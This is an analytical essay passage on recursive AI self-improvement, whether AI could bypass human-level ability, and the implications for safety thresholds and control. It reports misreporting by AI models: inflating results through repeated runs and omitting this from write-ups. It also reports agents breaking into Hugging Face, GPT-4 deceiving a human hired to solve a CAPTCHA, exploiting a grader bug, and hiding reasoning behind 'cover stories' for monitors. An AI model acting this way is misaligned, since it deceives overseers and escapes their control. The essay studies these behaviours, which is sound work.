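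The argument shows that the first machine could design machines better than people can, but it doesn't show that each generation will improve on the last by a useful amount. For instance, an optimising compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run, can make itself faster by translating its own source code. This self-improvement ends after one round, because translating the same code again produces an identical program.

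Good also starts from a more capable machine than the loop requires. The machine only has to be good at AI research, and it could be poor at singing, comforting people or counting coffee mugs in a photograph. Self-improvement could therefore begin before any machine is human-level overall, and it could cause AI to bypass the human level.

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI could improve AI, and compare each with a way people became more capable. The most familiar is better code and design, which they compare with genetic evolution. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Because a machine can edit its own design faster than genes change, this route could matter much more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.

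A system can also improve through data, much as people do through culture. One generation produces proofs, programs and worked solutions, and the next learns from them. AlphaZero became superhuman this way while its basic design stayed fixed. Genewein and colleagues think language models may already be improving in the same way.

The remaining route is division of labour. Specialists do more with the same resources, which frees resources for more specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food. Today's groups of AI agents gain less from specialisation than human societies do, because many consist of one general model given different instructions. They benefit mostly from working in parallel.

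### A simple model of the loop

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much better AI becomes for a given amount of research. In a simple model,

A = R^r

dR/dt = A

R is the total AI research done so far. A is the level of the software, measured by how much research AI systems can do per unit of time on a fixed supply of chips. In the second equation, AI systems do all the research, so R grows at rate A. The exponent r is the return to research. If R doubles, A grows by a factor of 2^r, which is about 2.3 when r is 1.2 and 1.7 when r is 0.8.

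The table shows how R grows from a starting value of 1.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

When r is 1, R grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into five units of time. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so R keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. At time 5, the software level A is 148 if r is 1 and only 16 if r is 0.8.

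The three columns are nearly the same at time 1, so someone who saw only the start of the process would find it hard to tell which value of r was correct, even though the outcomes are very different later.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains a version that economists use, which separates two reasons for diminishing returns:

dA/dt = k A^(1 + λ − β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers do twice as much, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. The simple model above assumes that λ is 1, so its r is 1/β.

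Ord's main point is that the infinity comes from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, a developer trains a new model, uses it, and later trains another. If this cycle has a minimum length, growth can be faster than exponential but can never reach infinity. Fixed delays in making chips rule out infinite growth for the same reason.

The length of the cycle also has a large effect on R long before infinity becomes an issue. If r is 1.2 but a new model becomes available only once per unit of time, R is about 76 at time 5, about half its value under continuous improvement with r at 1. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can improve an existing model faster through further post-training, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

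### Estimates of r and the dispute about computing power

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues, who calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress.

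Chan and colleagues stress that the estimates rest on limited data, and differences within the range matter. In the simple model, a tenfold acceleration from the same initial pace of software progress takes nearly three times as long if r is 1.2 as if it is 1.9. An r of 1.2 is also close to 1, where the acceleration would disappear.

The most important objection is probably that computing power is limited. AI researchers need it for their experiments as well as for their own reasoning. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month. If better software lets it run a hundred times as many AI researchers, they will still have to share those 100 experiments.

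Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but how much this helps depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If small models reliably show what will work in large ones, researchers can keep their experiments small, and each gain in efficiency lets them run more. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, efficiency gains do not increase the number researchers can run. Working from limited data, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that software improvements alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in this way.

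Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might learn to do this better. But some techniques that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers may need a large experiment to find out which. Companies know far more than outsiders about how they divide their computing power between experiments and other uses, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report this.

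Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and so limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues report a model by Tom Davidson and others in which improvements in both hardware and software can still set off an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. There are no data yet on which tasks will be hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Several of them work at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have a commercial interest in this work but can also observe it most closely.

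### Two sceptics

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion need very strong evidence and do not have it. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A single slow part of the improvement process can also hold back the rest, and growth that looks explosive usually meets a limit.

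Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder, but point out that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by diverting computers from other work. If effective computation kept growing at the rate they estimate, running 18 AI researchers would cost as much in about 15 months as running one does today.

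The chip example also supports Thorstad less than it appears to. While research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times, so r was about five by that measure. This figure is weak evidence about AI, because transistors are not researchers, but it shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r remains well above 1.

Thorstad's doubt that high returns will last is better supported. If r fell below 1 after R had grown a hundredfold, the acceleration would end, but the hundredfold growth would already have happened. A bypass in time needs only enough growth to cross the human range, so Thorstad's argument is stronger against unlimited growth than against a short burst.

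François Chollet objected on different grounds in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is bound to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain raised in an octopus's body might not survive. Most of what people can do depends on language, books and tools inherited from others, so a better brain alone would not accomplish much more. Chollet concluded that civilisation improves itself, but that no single mind could improve itself explosively.

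Chollet's objection is a good one against the idea of a lone machine rewriting its own code, but it is weaker against self-improvement through data and division of labour. A million copies of a system that share tools, notes and results would have something like a culture, and it could grow much faster than ours. The objection still applies where progress depends on the physical world, since even a very large group of machines has to wait for experiments to finish.

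He also argued that science has advanced at a roughly steady rate although the number of scientists has grown exponentially. How true this is depends on how progress is measured. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold every year, which is exponential progress. But a steady fall in the computation needed need not mean steady growth in what AI can discover, so the disagreement is partly about what A in the model should measure.

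### How much AI research machines can do

AI already does a large share of the work in AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. By August 2026, AI was also doing 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. If the 26% refers to the share of time the work used to take, cutting that time to zero would make the whole process only about 1.35 times as fast.

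*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI can make a discovery in AI research from start to finish. Two models had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

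GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous count put this at 35%, but Sol's method slowed training and seems to have come from earlier work the model had already been exposed to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so even a useless method looks good this way. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

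Newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, though its output did not mention this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 did not match it when given the paper's text. These models therefore had difficulty implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

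In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions that had no single score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

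They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including debugging computers, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting the results. People stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

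The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. They spent less than half their budget for model use. AI reviewers kept rejecting their drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, but the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of changing their approach.

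Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Every model in these two studies that had not seen the answers now has a stronger successor.

AI does much better when the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Public tests measured the results, and each attempt took about half an hour on one processor. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start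 from did not improve their results.

These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed both of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, so the difference must lie mostly in the task. An agent with a quick and reliable score can tell when to abandon an idea, but on the two open questions it had to decide for itself what evidence would settle them. Prime Intellect, which ran 153 automated attempts to speed up training of a small model, is not sure that methods found this way would work for training real ones.

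### A bypass without human researchers

The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that people now make less than a tenth of the decisions about the direction of its research. This seems to conflict with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found, but they could both be true if people still make the most important decisions, such as which questions to pursue and which surprising results to believe.

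For now, AI could most plausibly bypass the human level without human researchers in areas where a computer can score the work. Developers could let AI speed up programs, write better training problems and improve its own mathematical ability with little supervision. Abilities that are hard to score would improve more slowly, so the system's ability profile would become more uneven. That would make a bypass in profile more likely, even if the overall pace of progress changed little.

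A bypass in time requires more, because AI would have to take over nearly all of the research, including the judgement, and r would have to stay above 1 for long enough despite the limits on experiments. Fable 5's useless training method shows what could go wrong if people left the research too early. A system that adopted such methods for its successor would use computing power on chance results, and its real r could be much lower than its reports suggested.

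AI may be able to learn research judgement. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study recognised many of the faults that the agents failed to correct, so developers could perhaps use such reviews as a reward in training. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers would have to test the reviewers on good papers too to find out whether their reviews are useful.

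Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people months. Even then, its route would not have bypassed the human level, because the systems that did the research would have learned from human writing. Their successors might learn mostly from the output of earlier machines, in which case human examples would matter less with each generation.

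## What a bypass would mean for catastrophic risk

Many plans for dealing with dangerous AI assume that people will see a human-level machine before they face a superhuman one. If AI bypasses the human level, people who wait for a human-level machine may act too late.

### Waiting for the wrong signal

Suppose a government plans to impose strict controls once a machine matches an average adult at everything. A company then builds a system that hacks better than any expert but cannot reliably count the objects in a photograph. Because the system does not meet the government's threshold, the company can keep improving it and connecting it to customers' computers. Newspapers report its most basic mistakes, and officials conclude that dangerous AI is many years away. The controls begin only when the system's weakest ability reaches the human level, and by then nobody may be able to stop its attacks.

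The length of the delay depends on how "human level" is defined. In the earlier example, a machine's three skills double every year and reach a typical person's level in years 2, 5 and 12. Suppose the first skill is hacking, and it becomes dangerous at ten times the typical person's level, in year 5.3. A rule that waits for every skill to reach the human level takes effect nearly seven years too late. A rule that waits for the geometric average of the skills to reach that level is one year late, and one that uses the ordinary average is almost two years early.

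Schneider thinks people who regard strict AGI as a necessary step towards superintelligence could overlook existing systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* summarises her warning that if we expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent, "we might be caught off guard". She agrees with Bostrom and others that humanity may have only one chance to bring a superintelligence under control, so missing the warning signs could be very harmful.

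She also doubts that the danger has to come from a single machine. AI services from different companies could interact and produce behaviour that none of their owners intended or fully understands. Each company trains and tests its own system, so the tests might miss problems that arise only when the systems interact.

### How much protection weaknesses give

A system's weaknesses also limit the harm it can do. Suppose seizing power takes ten steps, each requiring a different ability. A system with a 99% chance of success at nine of them and a 10% chance at the other would succeed only about 9% of the time, and a failed attempt would alert people.

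However, a machine can sometimes get help with the things it does badly. Schneider mentions a test in which GPT-4 needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. It hired a person to solve it, claiming to be visually impaired. If the machine in the earlier example could hire someone who was sure to complete the last step, its chance of success would rise to 91%. Human criminals can also supply what a machine lacks. A gang that already knows how to choose victims and launder money needs a machine only for the hacking.

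An AI's weaknesses therefore give the most protection when a harmful plan requires abilities the AI lacks and nobody else can supply them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, thinks inexperience of the physical world may not be enough protection. He argues that people could have very little chance of controlling a superintelligence even if it had trained entirely inside a data centre (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

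Weaknesses can also give people time to notice a problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began the rewrite after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. People responded to this warning, but the first serious failure of a stronger system may be harder to recover from, and a company in a close race has a reason to skip such monitoring to save computing power.

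### General milestones and thresholds for single abilities

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so applying this trigger requires comparing AI with human performance and deciding which work counts. When OpenAI's president said that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, others denied it, and a safety rule triggered by AGI would have led to the same argument.

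A threshold for one dangerous ability avoids much of this dispute. OpenAI sets several such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for managing severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards before release, whether or not it was human-level overall.

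Some thresholds for single abilities do compare models with people. In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The last test measures only the pace of progress, so it would still work if AI never resembled a competent human researcher.

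Thresholds also have weaknesses. A poor test can miss an ability, much as one set-up missed some of Astra's skill at the ARC-AGI-3 games. A company can change its own thresholds, and thresholds cover only the abilities somebody has thought of.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that would not require developers to predict which abilities will emerge. He expects new abilities to appear as models get better at predicting text, but says "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree not to go beyond a set level of prediction until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. He proposes measuring that level by log-perplexity, the average of the error −log p that a language model minimises during training. Pachocki expects major new abilities when it falls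 to about 0.68–0.70.

This limit isn't tied to the human level, but Davidmanheim points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total error of 700 on the same passage. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average errors per token are 0.70 and 0.50, even though they predict the passage equally well. Averaging over characters would solve this. Abilities that models gain in post-training are harder to account for, because they may not improve text prediction at all. Pachocki does suggest combining perplexity with other measurements.

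A rule can also apply at every stage, whatever abilities the system has. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. Uneven abilities could not delay this requirement, but someone would still have to judge whether the argument was sound.

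### Relying on AI to make AI safe

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and some plans rely on AI to do much of this work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and the team hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

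The human level mattered to this plan because an automated researcher at that level would be capable enough to help, but people could still check its work and control it.

OpenAI still has a similar hope. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that developers have steered progress towards both recursive self-improvement and "automated alignment researchers", according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary of the same title. 华尔街见闻's Chinese article on the essay, *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, reports him as saying that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how AI applies its training to new situations, and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more capable AI. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. As Patel describes Christiano's view, the hope is that AI will find a solution during the intelligence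 explosion.

If AI spent only a short time at the human level, people would have too little time to check its alignment research. Suppose people can check 50 results a month and need to check 600 before they trust a method, which takes a year. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a month, they will have checked only 50 results, even if a million copies of the AI researcher have produced many more.

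If AI never has a human mix of abilities, the plan could fail even when progress is slow. A system might become superhuman at hacking or deception before it was good at alignment research. Developers would then have to rely on a dangerous system to do the research meant to make it safe.

Part of the plan would survive a bypass, because it needs a machine that becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, not necessarily a human-level one. The agents that beat human researchers at reducing bad behaviour in language models are some evidence that this is possible. But those agents could score their methods on public tests, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a superhuman system is trustworthy.

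Developers can also use a weaker model they trust to watch a stronger one. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 check programs GPT-4 had written for suspicious code, so that people could review the worst cases. The method doesn't require either model to be human-level, but it probably becomes less effective as the capability gap between them grows. A very fast bypass would widen that gap.

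People could also make the human-level period longer by slowing AI development. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal them, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Genewein and colleagues expect economic and military competition to work against any slowdown.

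### Judging work that people cannot follow

An AI that does research needs somebody to judge its work. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem" in which nobody knows how to give fast, detailed feedback on general ability once a system's work is too advanced for people to judge. People can sometimes check an answer without understanding it, as when they use the proof-checking program Lean to confirm a long proof. But they have no such check for a plan to reform a health service, or for a claim that a new model is honest.

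Errors in feedback do more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose a grader approves every good answer and 2% of the bad ones. If half of 1,000 answers are good, it approves 500 good answers and 10 bad ones. On a harder task, where only 10 are good, it approves those 10 and about 20 bad ones, so training rewards bad answers twice as often as good ones. The system may then learn to produce the kind of bad answer the grader approves, which makes the problem worse.

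People also design automatic graders mainly for the behaviour they expect. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and others in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the researchers. AI might therefore help to supervise AI, although the supervisors could also be persuaded to cheat.

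Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to get better feedback. AI could write new tests as fast as systems master the old ones, but it is hard to make a finite set of tests that measures general ability. Developers could instead set open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, but the results would come slowly and be hard to interpret. Neither approach ensures that a system is safe as well as capable.

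Poor feedback might slow a bypass, but more for some abilities than others. Developers can easily tell whether an attack on a computer has succeeded, but not whether an AI system is honest, so hacking ability could advance well beyond the human level while they are still looking for a good measure of honesty.

Developers have partly avoided the evaluation problem by having models write out their reasoning, which people or other programs can read. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them.

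### Whether human-like AI would be safer

People can follow a model's written reasoning only if it resembles human reasoning, which is one argument for building machines that think like us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that the stranger a mind is, the more easily we can miss what it is doing. We can often predict what people will do because we know what we would do in their place.

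In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as an "intellect we don't fully understand". According to 华尔街见闻, he argues that machine intelligence comes from a process very unlike human evolution, so we cannot assume it will share our morals or apply a principle to new cases as we would.

An AI that partly resembles us can be more misleading than one that is obviously strange, because the resemblance encourages us to assume that the rest of its mind is familiar. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but still broke into the company's computers. A person who refuses to trick a receptionist usually won't burgle the office either, so anyone who judged the agents by human standards might have trusted them too much.

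The article also describes Pachocki's doubts about two ways of teaching AI to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but that behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. They can also rely on the ideas of goodness that a model picks up from human writing, but under intense training on hard problems, the model may learn to make excuses for whatever works. If so, a model's human-like character could become a worse guide to its behaviour as developers use more reinforcement learning.

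Even a machine that thought like a person could be dangerous. People lie and seek power, and a close copy of a human mind might do the same. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, we might understand its motives and still be unable to stop it. Human-likeness is most useful for safety when it helps people follow a system's reasoning or predict how it will apply its values, and a friendly manner in conversation does little for either.

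### Opinion in late 2026

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (reported in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped that governments would slow it down.

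Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years, so his coin-flip estimate implies that the risk would rise. These are one expert's judgements, and others could reasonably give very different numbers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

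On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but were already difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

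The sources are unnamed, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the tests. If the sources' account is right, controlling AI has become a practical problem before any machine is superintelligent, as we would expect from the argument about uneven abilities.

Others think the subject receives too much attention. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as the constant surveillance of warehouse workers. He thinks such talk also benefits the companies that build AI, because they can present themselves as humanity's protectors and ask for more money and less regulation.

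The Axios report gives some support to O'Sullivan's concern, since it describes a proposal for AI companies to keep their most powerful models for themselves, which would concentrate power. But commercial interest poorly explains why employees would want their own companies to stop training. O'Sullivan also wrote before the Hugging Face break-in, when the harm from AI escaping control was more hypothetical.

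Thresholds for single abilities could help both sides, because they apply to present harms as well as future ones. If criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are in the same danger whether or not the AI is superintelligent.
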